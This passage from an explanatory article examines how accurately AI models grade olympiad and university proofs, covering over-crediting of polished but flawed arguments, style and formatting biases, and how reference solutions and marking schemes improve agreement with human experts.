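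Hard problems might still be harder to grade for other reasons, such as longer proofs. Comparing two judges that solve different problems would control for this. Suppose o3 solves some problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't, and vice versa, and both grade the same attempts at all of them. If each judge is more accurate on the problems it solved, neither the quality of the attempts nor the difficulty of the problems can explain the difference. ProofBench already contains much of the necessary data, because o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all served as both solvers and judges. But it has only one proof per model and problem, so the result would be noisy.

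#### Partial versions of the experiment

Ospanov and colleagues removed much of the link between a problem's difficulty and the quality of attempts at it. They chose a target score at random for each attempt, then planted errors in a correct solution to match it, so bad attempts were as likely on easy problems as on hard ones. But they used only six problems, which is too few to compare problems the judge solved with ones it didn't. A correct solution with planted errors also differs from an attempt whose writer got stuck.

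Another approach is to keep the same proofs and judge but vary how much work has gone into the problem. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*. They argue that a judge that can't solve the problem should be trusted only with right-or-wrong verdicts, because it can't tell how easily a gap could be fixed. A new idea can even lower an attempt's score, because it gives the judge new difficulties to notice.

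The researchers had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade 1,000 AI-written proofs that already had human scores. In one condition, they also gave it three attempts at the same problem by their own solving system, which fails on many of the problems. These attempts reduced the judge's mean absolute error from about 1.8 points to 1.4, without any human solution.

This fits the idea that working on a problem makes a judge better at grading it, but the extra attempts also made the judge more lenient. The judge was prompted to be very strict, and it gave fewer than 6 points to 26% of the proofs that deserved 6 or 7 without the attempts, but to only 9% with them. The share of worse proofs that it gave 6 or 7 rose from 17% to 27%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the judge being less strict.

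A study of error-finding has the same confound as ProofBench. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first wrong step in a solution, or to report that there was none. On the harder of two sets of problems, GPT-5 was right 70.5% of the time on problems it had solved and 24.6% on those it hadn't.

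But the two models were right on 73% to 97% of the error-free solutions and only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. A judge that nearly always reports no error will do well on easy problems, because more of their solutions are correct. Some of the failures on flawed solutions may also have come from step numbering. In one case, GPT-4 described exactly the error the human annotator had marked but got no credit because it numbered the step differently.

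### Why right-or-wrong verdicts show the opposite error

Zhou and colleagues found that as problems got harder, judges of finished answers mainly rejected more of the correct ones. In ProofBench, by contrast, the judge was too generous on hard problems. The results are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. A judge that compares final answers with its own will reject correct ones when its own answer is wrong. But many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so the judge has to look for mistakes, and it gives too much credit if it misses them.

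The studies also measure error differently. Zhou and colleagues looked at correct and wrong answers separately, so the number of each didn't matter. Bias is an average over all attempts. Hard problems produce many proofs that deserve zero, and a judge can only score those correctly or too high. In ProofBench, o3 without help also gave good proofs too few points, which is equivalent to rejecting correct answers, but there were few good proofs, so this had little effect on the average.

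The results of Ospanov and colleagues show how much bias depends on the mix of attempts. Their attempts deserved about 4 points on average, compared with about 2.4 in ProofBench. Without help, GPT-5 under-credited them by 0.87 points, although it had over-credited the ProofBench proofs by 1.03. Adding the bias to the experts' average gives the approximate average score from each judge:

| | Attempts with planted errors | ProofBench |
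|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 without help | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o without help | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Each judge gave nearly the same average score in both collections, while the experts' averages differed by 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the kinds of attempt were different, but it suggests that the average score a judge gives without help depends only weakly on how good the proofs are. Whether the judge over-credits or under-credits then depends largely on which proofs it is grading. On hard problems it will usually over-credit, because most attempts at them are bad.

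### Newer judges

Newer models have narrowed the gap between judges and experts but not closed it. Ospanov and colleagues tested several models newer than those in ProofBench, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without help, the best judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.53. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the best reached 0.69, while the two human annotators reached 0.76 with each other. Help made less difference than in ProofBench. For example, GPT-5's mean absolute error fell only from 1.71 to 1.56 points.

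*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, from complex analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts and seven AI judges scored the proofs on a six-level scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Every AI judge whose pass rate the paper highlights passed more, from 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%.

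These judges each had a detailed marking scheme for the problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and human experts had revised. The scheme for one problem about paths in graphs names the sets to define, the claim to prove by induction and the inequality that completes the proof. A judge with that scheme has most of a solution, even without a separate reference solution. *QEDBENCH* therefore shows that judges can still give too much credit when given a description of what a proof needs. It does not show how they grade without one.

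GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, differed from the experts by 0.13 on average, or about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. It still passed 38% of the proofs the experts failed, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

The bias also varied by field. In combinatorics, where the solvers did badly, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, where the solvers did very well, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low scores to judges demanding explicit steps that experts take for granted. A tendency to score towards the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results either whether solving ability is responsible.

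Replacing a judge with a newer model may not help much. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on 90 proofs, using a protocol from *RefGrader* in which the judge receives a marking scheme suited to the attempt's approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.74, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.77. Nemotron, a small model, reached only 0.56 in a single run but 0.73 when its scores were averaged over five runs. Averaging the scores of all three judges raised the correlation to about 0.8.

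Current judges can agree closely with experts about whether a proof is essentially complete. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a panel of IMO medallists agreed on this for 48 of 50 proofs. But the paper's marking scale allowed only scores of 0, 5, 6 and 7. Any attempt that fell short of a solution got zero, however far it got, so the judge never had to measure partial progress.

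## How fluent writing is mistaken for progress

Without help, o3 put some proofs in the wrong order. A likely cause is that a language model's prose stays fluent even when its argument fails, and a judge that cannot assess the argument may grade the prose instead. A pull towards the middle of the scale does not explain the wrong order.

### Three kinds of writing that can earn too much

None of these invented attempts at the five-point problem gets any closer to a proof that two of the points are at most √2/2 (about 0.71) apart:

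| Kind | What the contestant writes | Why it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Polished but false argument | Draw a disc of radius √2/4 around each point. The discs have a total area of about 1.96 and the square has an area of only 1, so two discs overlap | The discs can stick out of the square |
| True but irrelevant statement | A full proof that no three of the points form a triangle with area above 1/2 | A long, thin triangle has a small area, so the result does not limit distances |
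| Restatement | It is enough to show that two of these discs touch or overlap | This is the original problem in other words |

The disc argument looks like a finished proof, and its numbers and conclusion are right, but its reasoning is wrong. The same reasoning would show that two of any *three* points in the square are at most 0.71 apart, since three discs have a total area of about 1.18. Yet three corners of the square are at least 1 apart. A judge can find this error without knowing the real solution.

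The triangle result contains no mistake, so a judge has to know something about the goal to reject it. The restatement is even harder to reject because it concerns the goal and could be the first line of a good proof.

Ma and colleagues found a related fault in marking schemes written by AI models. Many gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, with no proof and no explanation of why it mattered. The experts who reviewed the schemes called this the most significant issue to fix. The models had been given the reference solution, so access to a solution does not guarantee that a judge will ignore statements that only sound relevant.

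### Why a judge relies on presentation

A judge that cannot assess the substance of an attempt still has to score it. Clear structure and correct terminology are reasonable signs to use, since people who understand a proof usually explain it better.

On some collections of proofs, cues like these predict correctness surprisingly well. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of AI-written proofs. It judged 75% of the proofs correctly, more than 5 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4. Even a rule that checked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

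The rule worked because the models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used dashes to separate sections. Neither fact determines whether a particular proof is valid. A judge that relied on such cues would do well on this collection but badly on a wrong proof by a model that is usually right.

### A model of a judge that weighs substance and style

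A simple model shows how much damage this can do. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the judge combines three estimates of the score an attempt deserves. The first comes from reading the substance (x), the second comes from the style (c), and the third is 3.5, the middle of the scale, which is the score the judge would give an attempt it knew nothing about. The judge weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error. This is the best way to average independent estimates.

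The style cue and the starting guess each have a typical error of 2 points, and so a precision of 0.25. If p is the precision of the judge's reading of the substance, then

score = (p·x + 0.25·c + 0.25·3.5) / (p + 0.5)

A judge that understands the problem well might have a typical error of 1 point, so p is 1. A judge that understands it poorly might have a typical error of 4 points, which lowers p to 0.0625. The table gives the scores when the judge's reading happens to be exactly right.

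| Attempt | Deserved score (x) | Style cue (c) | Score with p = 1 | Score with p = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but nearly worthless | 1 | 7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Clumsy but nearly complete | 6 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The first judge narrows the gap between the two scores but keeps them in the right order. The second reverses them because substance counts for one ninth of the score instead of two thirds. The order flips once the typical error in reading the substance exceeds about 1.8 points. The same weakness therefore leads a judge to give polished work too much credit and plain work too little.

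If every attempt is polished, as AI-written proofs tend to be, the style cue raises all the scores and no longer distinguishes between attempts. When the cue is 7 for every attempt, the second judge gives a worthless attempt 4.7 and a perfect one 5.4. GPT-4o behaved rather like this without help, averaging about 5 points on two collections of very different quality. That result does not confirm the model, since other causes would also produce a high, flat average.

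A starting guess of 3.5 may be too low for many judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot responses one at a time with no reference. The responses came in pairs, one preferred and one rejected. Some judges gave the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, and ties were common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in only 50% of pairs and gave both the same score in 42%. A rejected response can still be good, so some of these high scores may have been fair.

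Raising the starting guess from 3.5 to 5 adds 0.7 points to both of the second judge's scores, so the polished attempt gets 5.4 and the clumsy one 3.3. The clumsy attempt's score is still far too low.

### Polished proofs with basic errors

Problem B5 from the 2022 Putnam competition shows how much two readings of the same proof can differ. It involves independent random variables X₁, X₂, …, each equal to 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Contestants must find the values of p for which the sum a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ is always at least as likely to equal 0 as any other integer, for every choice of integers a₁, …, aₙ.

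Ma and colleagues had o3 grade a proof it had written. Without help, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. It gave the proof 1 point when it had help, because a log-concavity inequality in the proof fails when some aᵢ has absolute value greater than 1. Log-concavity means that the square of each probability is at least the product of the probabilities on either side of it.

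The error is easy to confirm with a single term whose coefficient is 2. This term takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1 − 2p, 0 and p, so the inequality would require 0 to be at least (1 − 2p)·p, which is false for every p strictly between 0 and 1/2.

This check doesn't require solving the problem. The judge without help could have tried a coefficient of 2, so its mistake did not come only from being unable to complete the proof. Log-concavity is a standard tool, and the claim holds for coefficients of 1 when p is small, so the claim probably looked routine. The reference solution and marking scheme may have helped mainly by showing the judge which steps needed a closer look.

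Ma and colleagues then inspected the 20 proofs on which the judge with help and the judge without it disagreed most, by at least 4 points on each. In 80% of them, a polished presentation concealed a fundamental logical error. This fits the idea that polish misleads judges, but there was no comparison group. If nearly all the proofs in the collection were polished, most of any 20 flawed ones would be too. The disagreements were also between two versions of an AI judge, rather than between a judge and an expert.

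#### Errors that remain with a reference solution

Help did not remove the problem. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which ProofGrader, which has both aids, had differed from the experts by at least 2 points in two or more of its five runs. The over-credited proofs showed three patterns:

- **The proof looked complete.** On a problem from the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad (APMO), o3 carried out several correct steps but rewrote a key condition wrongly, so that it seemed to hold for a whole range of values. The sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme well enough to earn a high score.
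- **The judge took a fatal error for a missing detail.** This happened with DeepSeek-R1's false claim that an expression is never negative.
- **The method was impressive.** On a 2023 APMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but never checked that its paths do not cross, which the proof needs.

ProofGrader also made the opposite error. In one geometry proof, o3 used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point. The judge treated everything that depended on that point as unjustified and scored the proof far lower than the experts did. This resembles the clumsy attempt in the model, although a judge that follows a marking scheme too literally could make the same mistake.

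Some judges were especially generous to their own proofs. With both aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-credited its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by only 0.45. DeepSeek-R1's proofs were worse, so a tendency to grade towards the middle of the scale would have inflated their scores more. Gemini may over-credit proofs written in its own style, or it may make the same mistakes when it grades as when it writes. However, o3 graded its own proofs slightly too strictly, and DeepSeek-R1 over-credited Gemini's proofs about as much as its own.

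In the attempts with planted errors that Ospanov and colleagues used, most of the text still read like a finished proof. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro over-credited these attempts by about 1.4 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.7 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-credited them by 0.7 points, so fluent text does not mislead every judge. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that some judges of university-level proofs rewarded persuasive but logically unsound language.

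### Predicting a verdict from the wording

If judges rely on wording, it should be possible to predict their verdicts without doing any mathematics. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school and competition problems with definite answers. Each judge saw two solutions and decided whether both, only one, or neither was correct. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four judges.

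Classifiers that used only grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts, and classifiers that used word choice predicted 71% to 76%. Their advantage over guessing is smaller than these figures suggest, because the judges answered "both correct" about half the time, and always guessing that verdict would have been right in 50% to 55% of cases. Word choice also reflects the topic and the method, not just style.

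A judge whose verdicts can be predicted from a solution's wording may still be checking the reasoning. Wording can reveal which model wrote the solution, and some models are right much more often than others, so even a judge that checked every line perfectly would give partly predictable verdicts.

Stephan and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers is more informative. They looked at pairs in which exactly one solution was correct, and found that judges did much better when the stronger model had written it. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

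| Correct solution by | Wrong solution by | Problems | Pairs | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (strong) | Gemma 2 2B (weak) | Competition | 1,655 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B (weak) | Qwen 2.5 14B (strong) | School | 20 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B (weak) | Llama 3.1 70B (the judge itself) | Competition | 62 | 15% |

Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models mislead the judge by writing more convincingly. The result could also arise because the judge and the stronger models make the same mistakes, and in the last row the judge had written the wrong solution itself. The bias toward stronger models does little harm to the judge's overall accuracy, since the weaker model is rarely the one that is right. It matters most in the rare cases when the weaker model is right.

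### Changing the presentation and nothing else

To separate style from substance, researchers can rewrite an answer without changing what it claims. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in this way. If x is a question with its answer, T is a rewriting that preserves the facts and the logic, and s is the judge's score, then an unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over repeated gradings. Any consistent difference must come from the presentation.

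#### Tone and facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of changing the facts and changing the style. They altered all of one model's answers to general chatbot questions in the same way and measured how much of its score the model lost.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
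| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, penalised a rude tone far more than a false statement. This is partly defensible for a chatbot, whose tone matters to its users, but tone should not affect a proof's score. The judge may also have missed the factual errors, in which case the result shows that it was bad at detecting errors rather than giving them little weight.

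The same researchers asked four judges to score answers for style, correctness and three other qualities, as well as overall. Across models, the style scores correlated with the overall scores at 0.999, and the correctness scores at 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting test because each judge gave all the scores for an answer, so its overall impression may have determined the style score rather than the reverse.

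#### Formatting and length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested newer judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. To test for length bias, Soumik paired answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but should have been no better. A positive score on this test means the judge preferred the longer version more often.

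| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because the sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

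The preference for length was less consistent. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, but all five usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one, so they were not responding to length alone.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured a preference for formatting by adding a bullet point to an answer, and found that the result depended on the answer's length. A bias measured on short answers may therefore not predict well how a judge treats a two-page proof.

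Of these tests, the one with padded answers is also the most similar to adding irrelevant content to a proof, but tests on chatbot answers can only suggest how a judge would score proofs. A direct test would add true but useless lemmas or restatements of the problem to proofs with known scores and check whether the scores went up. Rewriting the same proofs in plainer language would show how much polish affects the scores.

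#### Training a judge to be less generous

Researchers can also make a cue useless to a judge by collecting right and wrong solutions from the same source. Mahdavi and colleagues did this with 19 hard problems that have numerical answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from two models, so knowing the problem or which model wrote the solution gave a judge no advantage.

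They then trained a judge, a version of Qwen3-30B, on thousands of proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On the balanced set, where accepting every proof would have scored 50%, it rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. They suspect the judge had mainly learned to be stricter and to recognise badly written proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

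Ospanov and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3.5-27B on flawed proofs with known scores. Without help, the model under-credited proofs by 3.4 points on average before training and over-credited them by 0.2 after. But its weighted kappa rose from −0.11 to just 0.06, so it agreed with the correct scores little better than chance and had not learned to tell good proofs from bad ones.

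### The Dr. Fox lecture

A fluent presentation with little content can also impress people. *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, describes a lecture on mathematical game theory and the training of doctors, given by an actor who knew nothing about the subject. The researchers introduced him as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" and had coached him to be charming and funny while contradicting himself and using invented words and meaningless references. The 55 people who heard him, live or on videotape, included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, and most rated the lecture favourably.

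The experiment had no comparison lecture, so it could not show whether a dull expert would have received lower ratings. The researchers also introduced Fox as an authority, which may have influenced the audience as much as his delivery did. They did not test what anyone had learned.

Later experiments varied the delivery and content of lectures separately, then tested the students. A 1982 review by Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry found that expressive delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test results, while the amount of content had a large effect on test results and a small one on ratings. These experiments are better evidence than the original lecture that listeners give a lot of weight to style.

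In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students. The students again rated the lecture favourably, but when the researchers asked directly whether they had learned anything, most did not say they had. They had enjoyed the lecture without thinking it had substance, and the original questionnaire had not given its audience a clear way to report that.

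## How reference solutions and marking schemes help

A judge that resorts to grading the quality of the writing usually does so because it can't identify what a solution needs. A reference solution supplies much of that information. The judge can then check which steps of the known proof appear in the attempt, mostly by comparing the two texts, instead of estimating how far the attempt is from a proof it has never seen.

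A marking scheme adds to the reference solution by stating how many marks each step is worth and listing remarks that earn none. A strong judge could work these out from the solution alone, but a weak one often can't.

### Work that the reference solution leaves to the judge

A sequence starts at 1, and each later term is c more than the number of divisors of the previous term, where c is a fixed natural number. With c = 3, it runs 1, 4, 6, 7, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle for every c.

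Let d(m) be the number of divisors of m. Every divisor of m except m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. Each term is therefore at most half the previous one plus c + 1, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. There are only finitely many possible values, so some value occurs twice. Since each term determines the next, the sequence cycles from there.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, print a marking scheme for this problem, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote:

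| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| State or prove d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, or a stronger bound | 1 |
| Combine the bound with the rule for the next term | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Show that some value must repeat | 1 |
| Conclude that the sequence is periodic | 1 |

Suppose a contestant writes: "A number above 2 has fewer divisors than its own size, so d(m) < m. The terms therefore cannot grow forever, so the sequence is bounded, some value repeats, and the sequence is periodic." A judge who compares this with the reference solution finds a bound on d, a claim of boundedness, a repeated value and a cycle, all in the right order. The only difference is a slightly weaker inequality, so 5 or 6 points might seem fair.

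The attempt is almost worthless. The bound d(m) < m shows only that each term is less than the previous one plus c, which doesn't rule out that the sequence keeps growing. To notice this from the reference solution, the judge has to ask why the proof needs m/2 rather than m. The scheme makes that unnecessary because it lists this claim among the remarks that earn nothing, along with deducing periodicity from a boundedness that the contestant has not proved.

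This may be why a reference solution barely improved DeepSeek-R1's grading in Ma and colleagues' tests, while a marking scheme more than halved its error.

Schemes written by a model have their own faults. Another scheme that Qu and colleagues print is for counting pairs of grid paths that do not meet. It awards 1 point for finding the total number of pairs, but it also gives zero to an attempt that finds the total and gets no further, so the judge has to decide which rule to apply.

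### How RefGrader builds a scheme for each attempt

Mahdavi and colleagues measured the two kinds of help separately. Their grading system, RefGrader, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro at every stage and takes its reference solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a forum where people post solutions to competition problems. It works in five steps:

1. **Cluster the references.** The model discards posts that are only comments, extracts two to five main ideas from each solution, and groups the solutions that have the same ideas in the same order.
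2. **Match one to the attempt.** It picks the group whose ideas agree with those of the attempt for longest, counting from the start.
3. **Analyse the match.** It breaks the chosen solution into main steps and the smaller steps that each one requires.
4. **Design a scheme.** It divides 7 points among the main steps and sets deductions for missing smaller ones.
5. **Grade.** It looks for errors, both directly and by finding statements that contradict the reference, and then applies the scheme.

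The first, third and fourth steps do not depend on the attempt, so the system can do them in advance and reuse the results. Each new attempt then needs only matching and grading.

The researchers tried several ways of dividing the marks. The "approachability" version gives more marks to ideas harder to think of. In the five-point problem, cutting the square into four small squares would earn most of the marks. The "milestones" version gives marks for intermediate statements proved in an attempt, such as that two of the points share a small square. A hybrid combines the two. A shorter version finds a matching reference solution and grades directly against it, without a scheme.

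They tested all of these on two collections. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one solution to each of 90 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the proposed problems from which the IMO jury chooses. Human evaluators marked the errors in each solution and graded it from 1 (nothing useful beyond straightforward facts) to 4 (complete). They avoided the 0-to-7 scale because they expected graders to be less consistent on it. The researchers later converted the four grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

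The second collection, from MathArena, contained solutions by twelve models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, with human scores from 0 to 7. So many solutions scored zero that the researchers kept only about one in seven of them.

### What the scheme added to the reference

The table gives the mean absolute error in points on both collections, and the weighted kappa on MathArena.

| Method | Error, MathArena | Error, Shortlist | Weighted kappa, MathArena |
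|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Reference only | 2.27 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Reference and plain scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Reference and approachability scheme | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Reference and milestone scheme | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Reference and hybrid scheme | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

On MathArena, the reference solution alone reduced the error by only 0.05 points, even though the system had chosen one that resembled the attempt. Adding a milestone scheme reduced it by another point. The human scores differ from their mean by 1.87 points on average, so a judge that gave every attempt the mean score would have had a lower error than either version without a scheme.

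The approachability and milestone schemes did about equally well, and each did slightly better on one collection. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the hybrid did worse because the two ideas do not fit together. How hard a step is to think of depends on the solution it belongs to, but a contestant can reach a milestone through a different solution.

#### A judge that almost never scored below 3

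Without a reference solution, the judge separated complete proofs from the rest quite well. However, it almost never gave a score below 3, so its scores did not reliably distinguish attempts with some progress from those with none. With the reference solution alone, the judge gave worthless attempts somewhat lower scores. With a marking scheme, a simple cut-off separated attempts that deserved 0 or 1 from the others with high accuracy.

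The instructions may partly explain this. The judge without a reference had only general descriptions of each score, such as a "useful observation" for 2 points and a proof of a "non-obvious lemma" for 3. Most long attempts by an AI model contain something correct and not obvious. Whether it is useful depends on the rest of the solution, which the judge didn't have.

#### How much of the gain is only a change of scale

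If a judge's scores are all too high but in roughly the right order, a simple correction can fix much of the error without any mathematical knowledge. The published figures allow an estimate of how much. When a judge's scores have a correlation of r with the human scores, and the human scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best straight-line rescaling of the judge's scores leaves a root mean squared error of

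σ · √(1 − r²)

Root mean squared error is like mean absolute error but gives large misses more weight. On MathArena, σ is 2.42.

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Error as graded | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.67 | 2.75 | 1.81 |
| Reference only | 0.71 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Reference and approachability scheme | 0.79 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

Rescaling alone would bring the judge without a reference to 1.81, better than the approachability version achieved without rescaling. So most of the improvement on MathArena came from putting the scores on the right scale. The rest, from 1.81 to 1.48, came from telling better attempts from worse ones more accurately.

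The marking scheme is still needed because it works without any graded attempts. Fitting the rescaling requires experts to grade many similar attempts first, and the rescaling would be inaccurate on a collection with a different mix of good and bad attempts.

#### Repeating the grading

The five-step system makes more calls to the model than a single grading does, so its gain might come from the extra computation. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on the Shortlist problems by running each method several times and averaging the scores. Apart from the approachability version, no method improved consistently. Averaging cancels errors that vary from run to run, but it can't correct a judge that gives a worthless attempt 3 points every time.

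Averaging the grades from four different methods, all of which had a reference solution, gave an error of 1.11 points, compared with 1.19 for the best single method. The methods presumably made different mistakes on the same attempt.

### Counting only the progress on a list

A scheme still leaves room for generosity if the judge may add credit for whatever else looks promising. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, removed most of that room. Their automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines for the problem, and it can choose only four scores:

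- 7 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 6 for a proof with minor errors
- 1 for substantial progress that the guidelines explicitly mention
- 0 for everything else

Under the prompt's rules, initial observations, restatements that make no real headway, and partial results missing from the guidelines generally do not earn the point. In the five-point problem, this would rule out the restatement about discs and the irrelevant theorem about triangles without the judge having to assess either one. But the resulting score is coarse, because an attempt that has reached one listed result and an attempt that lacks only the last major step can both get 1.

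The grader scored proofs by 14 models on 60 problems. The models' average scores from the grader and from human experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

A judge's errors on individual proofs can partly cancel in an average, though. If its error on a single proof is typically 2 points and the errors are independent, its error on the average of 30 proofs is 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. It could therefore rank models well while often misjudging individual proofs. On the 840 individual proofs, the most common confusion was between scores of 0 and partial credit, so deciding whether an attempt had made any progress remained difficult even with a list.

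The guidelines also don't help with every false step. One problem gives positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A model's proof correctly noted that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, and then put the smaller quantity in place of the larger one:

8 · ⁴√(xyzt) ≥ xyzt

This does not follow. When x = 20 and the other three variables equal 1, the given condition holds, but the left side is about 16.9 and the right side is 20. The human grader gave the proof 0, while ProofAutoGrader accepted the substitution. A judge can catch this error without knowing any solution, and a reference solution that uses a different approach does not draw attention to it.

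#### The same kind of proof without guidelines

Luong and colleagues also tested how well models grade with only the problem and the proof. They collected 1,000 human-graded proofs, split about equally among four categories: correct, almost correct, partially correct and incorrect. Guessing would therefore be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right category for 54% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44%. When the researchers converted the categories to points, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 30% of the scale, or about 2.1 points, which is close to its error without a reference in the MathArena test.

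The guidelines may not explain the whole difference between these results and the correlations above 0.9. As Luong and colleagues point out, one test compares averages over 30 problems and the other compares single proofs. RefGrader is better evidence about the effect of guidelines, since each version graded the same attempts.

### When the judge writes its own reference

Researchers used reference solutions with AI judges before anyone tried to score partial progress in olympiad proofs. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with GPT-4 as the judge. They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions it could solve when asked separately, apparently because those answers had misled it. So they had GPT-4 solve each question first, without seeing the answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference for judging.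 In a small test, GPT-4 at first accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step while judging reduced this to 6, and giving it its own earlier solution reduced it to 3.

The judge in this test could already solve the question but failed to use that ability. The reference gave it an answer that the attempts had not influenced, rather than new knowledge.

*Do Before You Judge* tested the same technique with 11 judges, using attempts by three other models. Without a reference, the judges were too lenient. The share of answers they accepted was on average 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge's own answer helps reduce this leniency when it is right, because wrong attempts visibly differ from it. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, judges graded better with their own answers once they could answer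 more than about half of the questions correctly. According to the paper, this threshold will differ between tests.

A simple calculation shows why there should be a threshold and why it moves. A compare-only judge that solves a share s of the questions is right in s + (1 − s)/2 of cases, as long as it shares no mistakes with the attempts. If the same judge is right in a share u of cases when it reads the attempts without a reference, switching to comparison pays off when

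s > 2u − 1

The threshold is 50% for a judge that is right 75% of the time by reading, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Real judges do some of both, so this is only a rough guide.

A judge's own wrong answer can't supply what the judge lacked, so using it as a reference didn't help any of the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested on questions those judges had failed. The technique therefore improves a judge's average by helping on questions it can already solve.

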